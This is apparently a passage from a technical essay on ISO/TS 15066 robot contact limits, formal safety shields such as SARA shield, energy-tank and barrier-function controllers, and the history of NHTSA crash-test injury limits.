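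*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the standard's values for each body region. The chest has a quasi-static force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg. For a transient contact, the force limit doubles to 280 newtons, so the tissue may store at most 280² / (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, the reduced mass of the robot and chest is 8 kg, and the robot may move at up to 0.63 metres per second.

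If the person's back is against a wall, the chest can't recoil. The model represents this by making m_H infinite, so μ rises to the robot's 10 kg. With the quasi-static limit of 140 newtons, the permissible speed is 0.28 metres per second. Most of the drop comes from the lower force limit, since the higher μ alone would reduce the speed only to 0.56.

The same calculation gives very different speeds for other body regions, again for a 10 kg robot:

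| Body region | Quasi-static force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed if free (m/s) | Speed if trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Hand | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.16 |

The speeds for a free body part use the doubled limit, except for the face, where the standard doesn't allow doubling. A free hand is so light that the robot knocks it aside before the tissue compresses far. A trapped hand absorbs all of the robot's kinetic energy, so the permissible speed is less than an eighth of the speed for a free hand.

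Crash tests give the model some support. *Safe Robots* (2007) reports that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) hit a mechanical model of a head with robots weighing from 15 to 2,500 kg, and found that beyond a certain mass the severity of the impact depended only on speed. The formula gives a similar result for a free head of 4.4 kg, where increasing the effective robot mass from 15 to 2,500 kg raises the peak force by only 14 percent. If the head is trapped, the same increase in mass raises the force almost thirteenfold.

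The model also shows why it is hard to rely on stopping the robot after contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes early controllers that detected a collision from changes in motor current and then stopped the arm. With the values in the table, the force peaks about 28 milliseconds after first contact for a free chest and 4 milliseconds for a free hand, which leaves such a controller little time to react.

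### Limiting energy instead of speed

An engineer can also limit the robot's kinetic energy, and the two limits are equivalent if they come from the same model. The 10 kg robot has 2.0 joules of kinetic energy at 0.63 metres per second. This can exceed the 1.6 joules the chest may store because some of the energy goes into pushing the person away.

Some controllers cap the robot's kinetic energy at U. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, give the controller a virtual tank of energy and restrict its commands according to how much is left. Zanella and colleagues point out that capping the energy at U amounts to assuming the person is always trapped. This error is conservative. It makes little difference for the chest, but for a free hand it allows the 10 kg robot only 0.5 joules instead of 9.2.

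The standard and some earlier papers derive the limit by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the two masses don't bounce apart. In lecture slides for the Czech Technical University in Prague, Hoffmann (2024) calls this a worst-case assumption, because all the lost energy goes into the body. Zanella and colleagues show that the speed limit is the same without this assumption, because the force peaks before the masses could bounce apart.

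### What the spring leaves out

Real tissue is not a linear spring. The standard's stiffness for the chest is more than twice that of the stiffest unembalmed cadaver chest in the slow tests that King reviews. If a living chest were no stiffer than that one, the force at 0.63 metres per second would be at most 185 newtons, and the formula would be conservative. But a living chest is probably stiffer under a quick blow than a cadaver's is under a slow push.

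The formula allows too high a speed if tissue stiffens as it compresses. A force of 280 newtons compresses the model chest by 11 mm. Suppose a real chest also compresses by 11 mm at that force, but the force rises with the square of the compression. The real chest then stores only two thirds as much energy by the time the force reaches 280 newtons, so the permissible speed falls from 0.63 to 0.51 metres per second.

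The formula also assumes that no outside force acts on the two masses, but a robot's motors may keep driving the arm forward until the controller reacts. If a 10 kg robot hits a trapped chest at 0.28 metres per second while its motors push with a steady 50 newtons, the force peaks at about 199 newtons instead of 140.

In the model, the collision happens along a single line. A glancing blow presses less hard than the formula predicts, but it can scrape or slice the skin, which the model doesn't cover. The speed in the formula is the relative speed of the robot and the person. If someone walks into the arm, a controller that checks only the arm's speed will underestimate the force. A person who walks into a stationary 10 kg robot at more than 0.63 metres per second, a slow stroll, would exceed the chest limit.

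Contact area matters because the standard limits pressure as well as force. A larger area lets the robot move faster only while the pressure limit is the stricter of the two. Zanella and colleagues write that doubling the area from 1 to 2 square centimetres doubles the allowed speed, but this doesn't hold for slow pressing on the abdomen, where the standard allows 140 newtons per square centimetre but only 110 newtons in total. There, the force limit already sets the speed at 1 square centimetre. With a tip of a quarter of a square centimetre, the pressure limit allows just 35 newtons, so a robot limited only by force would move about three times too fast. Even the 35-newton figure assumes that the pressure is the same across the tip.

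### How much of the person moves

The standard's effective mass for a body part is often higher than the part's anatomical mass, because a blow to one part also moves its neighbours. Zanella and colleagues give the example of the forearm, which weighs about 1.4 kg in an average man but counts as 2 kg. The thigh weighs about 9.8 kg but counts as 75 kg, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person can't easily pull the leg away. A higher effective mass gives a lower permissible speed, so these choices are conservative.

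The only source on body mass in ISO's bibliography for the specification is a 1988 report on male military aviators. Using men's masses should make the formula slightly too cautious for lighter people, since a lighter body part recoils more easily. That extra caution doesn't correct for any differences in their tissue or sensitivity to pain.

The exact mass matters much more for the hand than for the chest. If the chest's effective mass were 75 kg instead of 40, the 10 kg robot's permissible speed would fall by only 5 percent. But if a worker holds the wrist stiff, so that the forearm's 2 kg moves with the hand, the permissible speed falls from 1.36 to 0.71 metres per second. A robot moving at the speed permitted for a loose hand would exert nearly twice the force limit on a hand with a stiff wrist.

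The most dangerous mistake is to use a free hand's mass for a trapped hand. Zanella and colleagues report that the standard's approach to quasi-static contact lowers the force limit but keeps the ordinary effective mass. For the 10 kg robot, this gives a speed of 0.68 metres per second. At that speed, the force on a trapped hand in the model is about 590 newtons, more than four times the limit. In *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration*, Byner, Clever and colleagues (2022), all four of whom worked for the robot maker ABB, proposed extending the standard's model to estimate forces and permissible speeds for clamping.

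Many robots also can't detect which body part they might hit, so engineers have to assume it will be the face. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a Franka Emika Panda, a light seven-jointed arm. It may move at an average of 1.74 metres per second if it can only hit an abdomen that isn't trapped, but the limit drops to 0.10 metres per second if engineers have to allow for a trapped face and use the standard's estimate of the robot's mass.

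### How much of the robot moves

The standard estimates the robot's effective mass as the payload plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. This estimate leaves out the arm's position and the direction of the blow, although both can greatly affect the effective mass.

A uniform 12 kg door is a simple example. If you push its outer edge so that it swings, it responds like a 4 kg object. If you push halfway to the hinges, it responds like a 16 kg object, although that part of the door moves only half as fast as the outer edge. If you push the outer edge straight towards the hinges, the door doesn't move, so its effective mass is infinite. The half-mass rule gives 6 kg in all three cases.

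For an arm with several joints, the effective mass in the direction u is:

m_R = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

The matrix M describes how strongly the joints resist acceleration, and the matrix J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Both depend on the joint angles, so the controller has to recalculate the mass as the arm moves. When the arm is almost straight, it can resist a push along its length as the door resists a push towards its hinges. The standard advises against any contact in such positions.

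The robot is slower than necessary when the half-mass rule overestimates the effective mass, and may be too fast when the rule underestimates it. Benzi and colleagues say that the rule often greatly overestimates the mass and call the resulting speed limit "severely conservative". Zanella and colleagues found that, for the Panda without a tool, the rule reduced the average permissible speed to 56 to 90 percent of the speed based on the configuration-dependent mass, depending on the body region. These are averages over many positions and directions, so the rule could still be unsafe in some positions. Zanella and colleagues also cite experiments from *Notion on the Correct Use of the Robot Effective Mass* (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that the rule is often too cautious but can miss hazards in certain configurations. *A General Safety Framework* calls the rule incorrect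 and notes that the final draft of the new ISO 10218-2 still used it.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose lowering the effective mass with software. Their controller makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, and in their simulations this allowed higher speeds. In a real collision, the motors would have to produce this response before the force peaks, which happens within a few milliseconds for a free hand.

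### Conflicting readings of the standard

Engineers also have to decide which limit and which masses apply. The definitions at the start of the ISO specification call a contact quasi-static if the body part can be clamped, and transient if it can't be clamped and is free to recoil. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out in *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper named after the specification, that later definitions in the specification add the duration of the contact. Neither category then fits a robot that hits a trapped hand and immediately backs away, because the hand can't recoil but the contact is short.

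Kirschner's team worked through the possible readings for four commercial robots. These are the results for a Franka arm hitting a trapped hand, with the transient limit of 280 newtons. The team measured the forces at two positions in the robot's workspace, one central and one further out:

| Reading of the standard | Calculated speed (m/s) | Measured force, central and outer (N) |
|---|---|---|
| The contact is short, so use a free hand's mass | 1.29 | Not tested |
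| The hand can't recoil; use the half-mass rule | 0.40 | 289 and 228 |
| The hand can't recoil; use the configuration-dependent mass | 0.55 | 413 and 347 |

The team didn't test the highest speed because they expected the force to exceed 500 newtons, the most their measuring device could take. Two engineers following the same document could therefore choose speeds that differ by a factor of three, and the faster robot could badly exceed the limit.

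With the half-mass rule, all four robots exceeded the 280-newton limit at the central position, by 9 to 147 newtons. The calculated speeds were about 8 percent lower than the formula gives for that limit, so the formula did slightly worse than these figures suggest.

The more accurate mass estimate made the result worse. The configuration-dependent estimate for the Franka was 2.9 kg and the half-mass rule gave 5.5 kg, but the forces at the central position match an effective mass of around 7 kg. Kirschner and colleagues think a realistic model would also need to include how quickly the robot detects a contact and how far it travels while braking. The half-mass rule probably compensates for some of this by overestimating the mass. Replacing it with the configuration-dependent mass, as several of these papers recommend, could remove an unintended safety margin. This result is for one robot,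 though, and Sami Haddadin, a member of the team, held shares in the company that made it.

Kirschner and colleagues also conclude that the formula is too cautious for the back because most of the forces they measured were well below the 420-newton limit. This conclusion is doubtful because the speeds they used were too low to produce 420 newtons. At 0.40 metres per second, the formula predicts about 176 newtons for the Franka against a back that can't recoil, and they measured 191 and 147 newtons.

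Engineers can avoid the formula by measuring the force directly. DGUV's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) says they must do this in everyday practice to ensure a robot complies with the limits. They still have to choose between the 140- and 280-newton limits for a short blow to a trapped hand. Measuring is also slow. Kirschner's team needed about 50 minutes to find a safe speed for one contact point and one body part, and estimates more than five hours for three points and two body parts. Small changes to the work cell can require repeating the tests. The team suggests publishing maps of the forces each robot produces at different speeds and positions, so engineers can start close to the right speed.

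### Looking up safe speeds in injury data

Haddadin has argued for leaving out the force calculation. *On making robots understand safety* (Haddadin and colleagues, 2012) proposes a program that supervises the robot's movements using data from injury experiments. The program uses the effective mass, speed and shape at each place on the robot that might hit someone. The data show which combinations cause an injury, so the program can find the highest safe speed for the current mass and shape and slow the robot down if necessary.

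The experiments on pig claws and chicken drumsticks by Kirschner's team provide data of this kind. An engineer who uses the data doesn't need to know the tissue's stiffness or the contact area, because the measurements already include their effects. The method can also be used for a screwdriver or a metal edge.

The robot's effective mass remains a source of error. The program also needs separate data for each shape and body part, and for free and trapped contact. If a tool's shape falls between two tested shapes, someone has to decide whether the results for the blunter one apply. The limits are also uncertain because animal tissue may not represent people well, and they allow painful contacts that the standard's limits are meant to prevent.

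Drop tests, like the spring model, leave out the force from a robot's motors. A robot that keeps pushing after contact could cause a worse injury than a falling weight with the same mass, speed and shape. Kirschner's tests with a real robot arm include this effect, but only for two tools at very low speeds.

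## Proving that a robot stays within contact limits

A speed limit protects people only if the robot arm has already slowed down by the time it touches someone, so the robot has to predict contacts, whatever the person does next. Jakob Thumm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich describe their safety program for this, SARA shield, in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the arm's kinetic energy at any contact stays below a limit T for the body part it hits. Evidence that a contact below T is harmless has to come from the pain and injury experiments behind the limit, because the proof doesn't show this.

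### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every state that a system could be in at a given time:

X(t) = { χ(t; x₀, u, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀, u ∈ U, w ∈ W }

Here χ is the state at time t, given a starting state x₀, control inputs u and disturbances w. X₀, U and W are the sets of all starting states, inputs and disturbances that the model allows. For a person, the inputs are their movements, which are unknown in advance but have a maximum speed.

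Suppose a camera locates a hand to within 2 cm, and its reading is 50 milliseconds old. If hands never move faster than 1.6 metres per second, the hand is now within 10 cm of the measured point. If the robot needs another 200 milliseconds to stop, a ball with a radius of 42 cm around that point contains every place the hand could reach before the robot stops.

Computers generally can't calculate the exact reachable set, so Thumm's team uses a larger set that contains it. They represent body parts and robot links (the rigid segments of the arm) as capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly check whether two capsules overlap. If the enlarged sets don't overlap, the real ones don't either, so the enlargement can cause false alarms but not missed contacts.

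### One cycle of SARA shield

On the team's test robot, the shield runs about 167 times a second, so it has 6 milliseconds for each cycle:

1. It plans an intended move, which takes the arm one time step towards its goal, and adds a braking move that stops the arm along the same path.
2. It computes every place that each robot link and each body part could occupy until the arm has stopped.
3. Where these regions overlap, a contact is possible, and the shield works out whether the robot could clamp the person.
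4. It compares the robot's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact.
5. If the whole plan passes, the robot makes the intended move. If not, it carries out the braking move from the last plan that passed.

The test in steps 3 and 4 is a logical condition, which the team calls the safety constraint. E is the kinetic energy behind the link that might hit the person:

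safe = (no contact possible) or (contact is free and E < T_free) or (clamping possible and E < T_clamp)

A plan is rejected unless this condition holds for every robot link, body part and time interval until the arm has stopped.

The proof that the robot stays safe indefinitely uses induction to show that it always has a tested way to stop. The robot starts at rest, which the team treats as safe. Suppose that at some moment it has a braking move that has passed the test. If the next plan also passes, the robot takes one step and keeps that plan's braking move in reserve. If the next plan fails, the robot uses its existing braking move and comes to rest.

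The proof doesn't depend on how the robot chooses its goals, so it holds even if a learned controller proposes a dangerous move. Thumm and Althoff originally developed this kind of shield for robots that learn by trial and error.

### Telling free contacts from clamped ones

A robot can clamp a hand against a table or wall, or between two of its own links. The simplest safe rule would be to assume clamping whenever the person's reachable set touches such a surface, but this would slow the robot down most of the time, because someone working at a table is almost always within reach of it.

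Thumm and colleagues therefore add conditions that exclude clamping. The robot can't clamp a hand against a table if the gap between robot and table is wider than the hand, or if every point on the link is moving away from the table. Every point must be checked, not only the nearest, because one end of a link can rise while the other swings down.

Two hands on top of each other are thicker than one, so a gap that is safe for one hand could trap both. The shield treats body parts that might be touching as a single part, adds up their thicknesses and applies the lowest of their energy limits.

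### The energy limits

These are some of the limits the team uses, in joules:

| Body part | Contact | Blunt | Wedge | Pointed corner | Sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Free | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.375 | 0.9 |
| Hand | Clamped | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Chest | Free | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chest | Clamped | 1.6 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Face | Free | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Face | Clamped | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

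In one experiment by Thumm's team, the robot arm had an effective mass of about 4.3 kg at the contact point. With that mass, a pointed corner may approach a free hand at up to 0.42 metres per second, but the limit is 0.10 if it could clamp the hand. The draft of ISO 10218-2 that the team used has a reduced-speed mode in which the robot may touch people at up to 0.25 metres per second. At that speed, the same arm would carry 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, more than six times the limit for clamping a hand with a pointed corner. The mode is meant only for blunt robots, but the team points out that a heavy blunt robot can also exceed the force limits at this speed.

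In the table, the energy limit for a wedge hitting a free hand is four times the limit for a blunt surface. This is because the blunt limits come from the standard, which is meant to prevent pain, while most of the limits for sharp shapes come from experiments on pig feet by Kirschner and colleagues, who looked for visible injuries. A wedge that hits a hand with just under 2 joules would probably hurt, even though the robot would satisfy the proof.

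### How much the shield slows the robot down

To measure the cost of this protection, the team recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks or driving screws, for three minutes each. They then simulated a robot moving between two points on the same table during each of the 30 recordings. The table shows how far the robot got along its path with a blunt tool, as a share of what it would have covered without any protection:

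| Method | Average progress |
|---|---|
| Stop while anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact becomes possible | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% |
| Haddadin's lookup of safe speeds in injury data | 83.4% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The results for sharp tools were almost the same, because most of the possible contacts were free contacts, which have fairly high limits. Haddadin's method came closest, but it assumes the person is standing still, so it offers no proof for someone who moves.

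The robot was switched off while the team recorded the six people, so nobody had a moving arm to avoid. This probably made little difference, because in a later trial with a real moving robot, the shield achieved 93.7 percent and the method that stops before contact achieved 55.9 percent. A job in which the robot constantly reaches down next to someone's hands would presumably benefit less, because more of the contacts could involve clamping.

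### The force measurements

The progress figures measure productivity. To test safety, the team made the robot press into a certified measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They tested each combination of five body parts and four tool shapes five times, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit.

The team entered the person's position by hand so that the shield always predicted a clamped contact at the sensor. The experiment therefore tested whether the robot slows down enough once such a contact is predicted, but not whether it detects the person or the danger of clamping.

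No standard gives force limits for sharp tools, so the team used the standard's spring model to convert their energy limits into force limits. For a hand clamped by a pointed corner, the 0.02-joule limit corresponds to about 55 newtons. The robot stayed below 55 newtons in the measurements, but this doesn't show that 55 newtons from a pointed corner is safe, because the force limit was calculated from the energy limit.

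### The pendulum test

To test free contacts, the robot hit a rigid pendulum weighing 1.1 to 6.1 kg, with energy limits from 0.1 to 0.7 joules. A motion-tracking system measured how high the pendulum swung, which gives the energy it received. This energy was always below the limit.

Thumm and colleagues take this as evidence that the robot's energy was below the limit too. They write that the robot's kinetic energy at contact can never exceed the pendulum's potential energy. But conservation of energy implies the reverse, that the pendulum can't receive more energy than the robot had. The robot may have had much more energy than it passed on.

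How much more depends on the masses and on how strongly the two bounce apart. In a head-on collision, the pendulum receives this share of the robot's energy:

share = m_R m_P (1 + e)² / (m_R + m_P)²

m_R and m_P are the effective masses of the robot and the pendulum. The number e is 1 for a perfectly elastic collision and 0 if the two don't bounce apart at all. Suppose the limit is 0.4 joules and a 4.1 kg pendulum receives 0.3. If the collision was perfectly elastic, the robot had about 0.3 joules and complied. If there was no bounce, the pendulum received only a quarter of the energy, so the robot had 1.2 joules, three times the limit.

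Even in an elastic collision, the lightest pendulum can receive only about two thirds of a 4.3 kg robot's energy, so it is a weak test. A 4.3 kg robot with 0.55 joules of energy would therefore pass a test with a limit of 0.4 joules.

The team noticed that at higher speeds the pendulum received much less energy than the limit allowed, and suggested that the collisions may not have been elastic after all. In that case, the readings underestimate the robot's energy most at high speeds. The experiment shows that the struck object received little energy. But the limits for free contact with sharp tools depend on Kirschner's pig experiments, which describe each impact by the mass and speed of the striking object, so calculating the robot's energy from its joint speeds at impact would have been a more direct check.

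### What the proof assumes

The proof holds only while several assumptions do:

- *The tracking system has a known maximum error and delay.* The team used laboratory motion tracking, and suggests laser scanners or depth cameras as alternatives. A hand hidden behind a box could break this assumption.
- *No body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second.* This figure comes from a standard on safety distances and is about the speed of a brisk walk. A quick reach or a startled jerk of the arm can be faster.
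- *People don't actively move into a harmful contact.* The shield allows for human movement when it predicts where a contact could happen, but not when it calculates the energy. If a person moving at 1.6 metres per second meets an arm moving at 0.4, their relative speed is five times the arm's, and the corresponding energy is 25 times as high.
- *The robot follows its planned path to within a known error.*
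- *The model of the workspace includes every surface against which the robot could clamp someone.* If someone leaves a crate next to the robot, the shield may treat a clamped hand as a free one. For a pointed corner, it would then allow almost 19 times too much energy.
- *Human skin is like the skin of a pig's dew claw.* The team applies the clamped limits for sharp tools to the whole body, including the face.

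The shield's guarantee also covers only the first impact. If the arm keeps pressing on a trapped hand, a separate program has to detect the contact and release the hand. The program used in the experiments took up to 100 milliseconds to react.

The energy check also has a small gap. The shield compares the robot's energy with the limit only at the start and end of each time interval, so the energy could be higher in between. The intervals are short, so any excess is probably small, but a strict proof would need a bound on it.

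### Checking the model against a real robot

The proof is about a model of the robot, but a real arm has friction, loose joints and noisy sensors. Researchers can connect the two by conformance checking, which means adding uncertainty to the model until it covers everything they have observed. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, require every measurement from the real robot to lie inside the model's reachable set.

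In the experiments, two robots hit a rigid surface at seven speeds from 0.1 to 0.25 metres per second, five times at each speed. The model treats the contact as a spring and a damper. An optimiser chose the model's parameters and the smallest amount of uncertainty that still covered the recordings. Keeping the uncertainty small matters because a model that allows almost any behaviour would cover every measurement, but a shield that used it would hardly let the robot move.

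Tang and Althoff call conformance necessary and sufficient for transferring a safety property from the model to the robot. In practice, researchers can check conformance only for the measurements they have. A worn gearbox or a heavier tool could produce a measurement outside the set the model predicts, and the proof would no longer apply.

Liu and Althoff also used conformance checking for human contact, to find out how fast a robot may move when it touches someone. Thumm and colleagues object that this method covers only contacts with the end of the arm and needs new measurements on many people for each robot and body part. SARA shield avoids those measurements by taking its limits from published tables, so it depends much more on whether the tables are right.

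### Checking the work cell in advance

SARA shield checks each movement just before the robot makes it, but engineers can also look for hazards before they build the work cell. Askarpour, Vicentini and colleagues developed SAFER-HRC for this purpose. The method describes the robot, the worker and the task in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. As *Co-Simulation of Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) explains, an automated model checker then tests whether any identified hazard's risk value can exceed a tolerable threshold. If it can, the engineer adds a countermeasure, such as slowing the robot down when the hazard occurs, and runs the check again.

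The check covers every case in the model, but engineers have to simplify the model to make it manageable. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) point out that such models have trouble representing the shape of a fence, the force of a collision or the time a robot needs to stop. Contact limits depend on these details. The check also covers only hazards that someone has already identified.

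Huck's team instead used a detailed simulation in which a virtual worker gets a reward for a contact whose estimated force exceeds the limit in ISO/TS 15066, and so learns to cause such contacts. The worker can combine six ways of walking with six postures. The researchers built six virtual workplaces, each with a deliberate safety flaw, and ran the search ten times in each. The search missed the flaw in one of the 60 runs, while a random search missed it in seven.

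This kind of search can find hazards but can't prove that none remain. A sequence of eight actions, each chosen from 36, can take about 2.8 trillion forms, and each run tried at most 320 sequences. Huck and colleagues therefore present the method as an aid to hazard analysis, not a replacement for it.

### Energy tanks and barrier functions

Some controllers guarantee an energy limit without predicting where the person will be. The energy tank of Benzi and colleagues is a number in the controller's software that works like a prepaid account. When the motors speed the arm up, the controller deducts the energy from the tank, and when they slow it down, the energy goes back. If nobody touches the robot, the arm's energy E and the tank's energy S always add up to the same total:

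E(t) + S(t) = E(0) + S(0)

The controller never lets the tank fall below a small reserve ε, so the arm's energy E can't exceed E(0) + S(0) − ε. If the tank starts with S(0) = T − E(0) + ε, E can never exceed T. Unlike SARA shield, this method doesn't need an accurate model of the robot's mass.

The simple proof fails when someone pushes the arm, because the push adds energy that didn't come from the tank. Benzi's team handles this by recording the outside energy in the tank and using a virtual damper to remove any excess. They tested the method only in simulation.

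Control barrier functions achieve a similar result by limiting how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe region. For an energy limit, the condition can be written as:

dE/dt ≤ α (T − E)

The constant α sets how late the controller may intervene. With α at 10 per second and a limit of 0.5 joules, an arm that has 0.4 joules may gain energy at no more than 1 watt. At the limit, it may not gain any. Zanella and colleagues describe how engineers use this constraint as a safety filter, which changes the task's command as little as possible. *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* (2024) analyses the energy version and tests it experimentally, and *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies barrier functions to the robot safety standard.

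Thumm's team criticises energy tanks for ignoring the person's position and therefore needing very cautious limits. This is a little unfair to Benzi's version, which can change the limit when a different body part is closest. But if someone leans forward and their face is suddenly closer than their forearm, the limit for a blunt contact drops from 1.3 to 0.11 joules, and a moving robot arm can't lose energy instantly. SARA shield checks for this before it lets the arm speed up.

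Engineers often prove that a controller is passive, meaning that it can't generate unlimited energy. Zanella and colleagues call it a misconception that passivity proves safety, because an energy tank that starts with a huge but finite amount of energy is passive and could still release it in one violent movement. They also warn that limiting energy alone isn't enough, since a robot can make sudden, dangerous movements by delivering its permitted energy very quickly. One recent tank design controls both energy and power, but it can't enforce a strict upper limit on both at the same time.

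### Whether the limit prevents injury

All the methods that limit the robot's energy take T as given, so their proofs would be just as valid if T were ten times too high. In the scheme that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed for AI systems, T would be part of the safety specification, and a verifier cannot detect errors in the specification.

A robot could be correctly proven to meet an energy limit and still exceed the force limit in the same standard. The energy limit for a blunt contact with the face, 0.11 joules, may be an example. With the standard's stiffness for the face, that energy corresponds to a force of about 128 newtons, but the standard's force limit for the face is 65 newtons, even for a short impact. At 65 newtons, the tissue would store only about 0.03 joules.

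The limits for sharp tools are even less certain, because heat-treated pig skin may be tougher than living human skin. Some of these limits are also at the bottom of the range the researchers tested. SARA shield allows a pointed corner to hit a free chest with 0.2 joules. In the experiments by Kirschner and colleagues, the lightest pendulum at the lowest speed carried about 0.18 joules on average. They therefore had few impacts below the limit to show that it is safe, and the corner cut the skin in some impacts at the lowest speed.

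Newer data address some of these problems. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) converts the results of the earlier pig experiments into energies and adds 1,080 tests in which the tool slid along the skin. These tests produced 80 cuts at an impact angle of 70 degrees and 27 at 45 degrees. The paper concludes that when the hand can recoil, sliding contact injures it less often than perpendicular contact. If that also holds for people, limits from perpendicular impacts are conservative for glancing blows, at least when the hand can recoil.

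The team sets each new limit at the 5th percentile of the energies at which an injury occurred. If 100 impacts cut the skin, about five of those cuts happened below the limit. The percentile depends on which impacts the researchers chose to run. If they added tests at higher energies, the additional injuries would raise the 5th percentile, although the skin would be no tougher.

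## Who decides how much risk a limit allows

Every proof that a robot stays below a limit starts from a number somebody chose. Experiments alone can't settle how much injury or pain to allow. For American cars, NHTSA decides, and it has to publish its reasons and defend them in court if car makers object. For industrial robots, an international committee decides, and its members come mostly from industry.

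### The first car limits

In the early 1970s, NHTSA ordered car makers to protect people who did nothing to protect themselves, which in practice meant fitting air bags. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed the limits in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). A crash dummy's head could score at most 1,000 on a severity index, its chest could decelerate at no more than 60 g except in very short peaks, and each upper leg could carry at most 1,400 pounds (6.2 kN).

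The limit of 1,000 came from Gadd's index, and regulators kept it when they replaced that index with HIC. This made the limit more lenient, because HIC is never higher than Gadd's index for the same blow. If a blow's acceleration rises and falls steadily and it scores 1,100 on Gadd's index, its HIC is about 950, so it passes.

The thigh limit also became more lenient, reaching 10 kN by 2000. On the risk curve that NHTSA later used for its star ratings, the chance of at least a moderate knee or thigh injury at the limit rose from about 7 to 35 percent. The comparison is rough because the dummies changed too.

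### What the court meant by "objective"

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of car importers challenged NHTSA's air bag rule in court. By law, a safety standard had to be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and be stated in objective terms. The court ruled for NHTSA on the first two points. The agency could demand technology that car makers hadn't finished developing, as long as it didn't ask for the impossible or put a company out of business. It could also prefer air bags to belts, since only 20 to 30 percent of people used lap belts and 1 to 5 percent used a lap belt with a shoulder harness.

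The rule failed because the court found that its test was not objective. The court defined an objective test as one that gives identical results under identical conditions and relies on instruments instead of opinions. NHTSA had adopted a dummy specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers that allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces measured at the head. The specification also left too much freedom in how the chest and head were built. Two dummies that met it could give different readings in the same car, so a car might pass with one and fail with the other.

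NHTSA admitted that the specification was incomplete but called it the best available. It promised not to penalise a car maker if a difference between dummies explained a failed test. The court dismissed this promise as "illusory", because the agency would have to make up to three subjective judgements to apply it. It struck down the dummy clause and postponed the air bag requirement until a reasonable time after NHTSA issued a better specification.

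Judge Miller disagreed with this part of the ruling. He thought "objective" should simply mean measurable, and that it applied to the injury limits and not to the dummy. He also warned that the decision would indefinitely delay a device that could save lives. That was a serious drawback, but the majority also had a good reason, since a car maker faced substantial penalties for failing a test whose result it couldn't predict.

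The car makers had also argued that the dummy was a poor predictor of how people respond in a crash, but the court declined to rule on this. A later court, in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, said the 1972 judges had found that the dummies did not replicate several human characteristics, which goes further than their ruling did. Repeatable readings don't necessarily predict injuries. A steel block with an accelerometer, for example, would give very repeatable readings but predict very little about injuries. Chrysler's case established that a dummy's readings must be consistent, but left NHTSA to decide whether they represent human injuries.

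The judges also told NHTSA to reconsider how the rule treated convertibles and sports cars. A soft-top car can't pass a rollover test that requires the dummy to stay inside, and Congress had not wanted safety standards to eliminate such cars. Buyers' freedom to choose a less protective car therefore affected how much risk the rule could allow.

### From 1,000 to 700

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) replaced the HIC limit of 1,000, calculated over at most 36 milliseconds, with a limit of 700 over at most 15. The American car makers' association had recommended both new figures, and Canada already used them. NHTSA argued that the new limit was about as strict as the old one for long blows and stricter for blows shorter than about 25 milliseconds. It wanted the extra protection for children and small adults.

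The comparison is easy to check for a blow with constant acceleration:

| Duration of the blow | Highest acceleration, old limit | Highest acceleration, new limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 ms | 85 g | 74 g |
| 21 ms | 74 g | 74 g |
| 36 ms or longer | 60 g | 74 g |

The new limit is therefore more lenient for a long, steady blow. A dummy's head that decelerates at 65 g for 40 milliseconds scores 1,226 under the old method and fails, but scores 511 under the new one and passes. In real blows the deceleration rises and falls, so the difference is usually smaller, but calling the limits "equivalent" still overstates their similarity.

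NHTSA didn't state an acceptable probability of injury when it explained its HIC15 limit of 700. Only its later rating curve links that value to a risk of serious head injury, which is about 11 percent.

Most of the argument was about people of other sizes. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers wanted HIC limits of 779 for the small female dummy and 723 for the six-year-old dummy, the figures given by the usual scaling rules. NHTSA kept 700 for both. The original head data came from elderly adults, and the agency saw no reason to assume that they were all the size of an average man. NHTSA's own scaling also gave 723 for the child, but the agency had no data showing that a child's head tolerates more than an adult's. It wrote that "judgment must be used".

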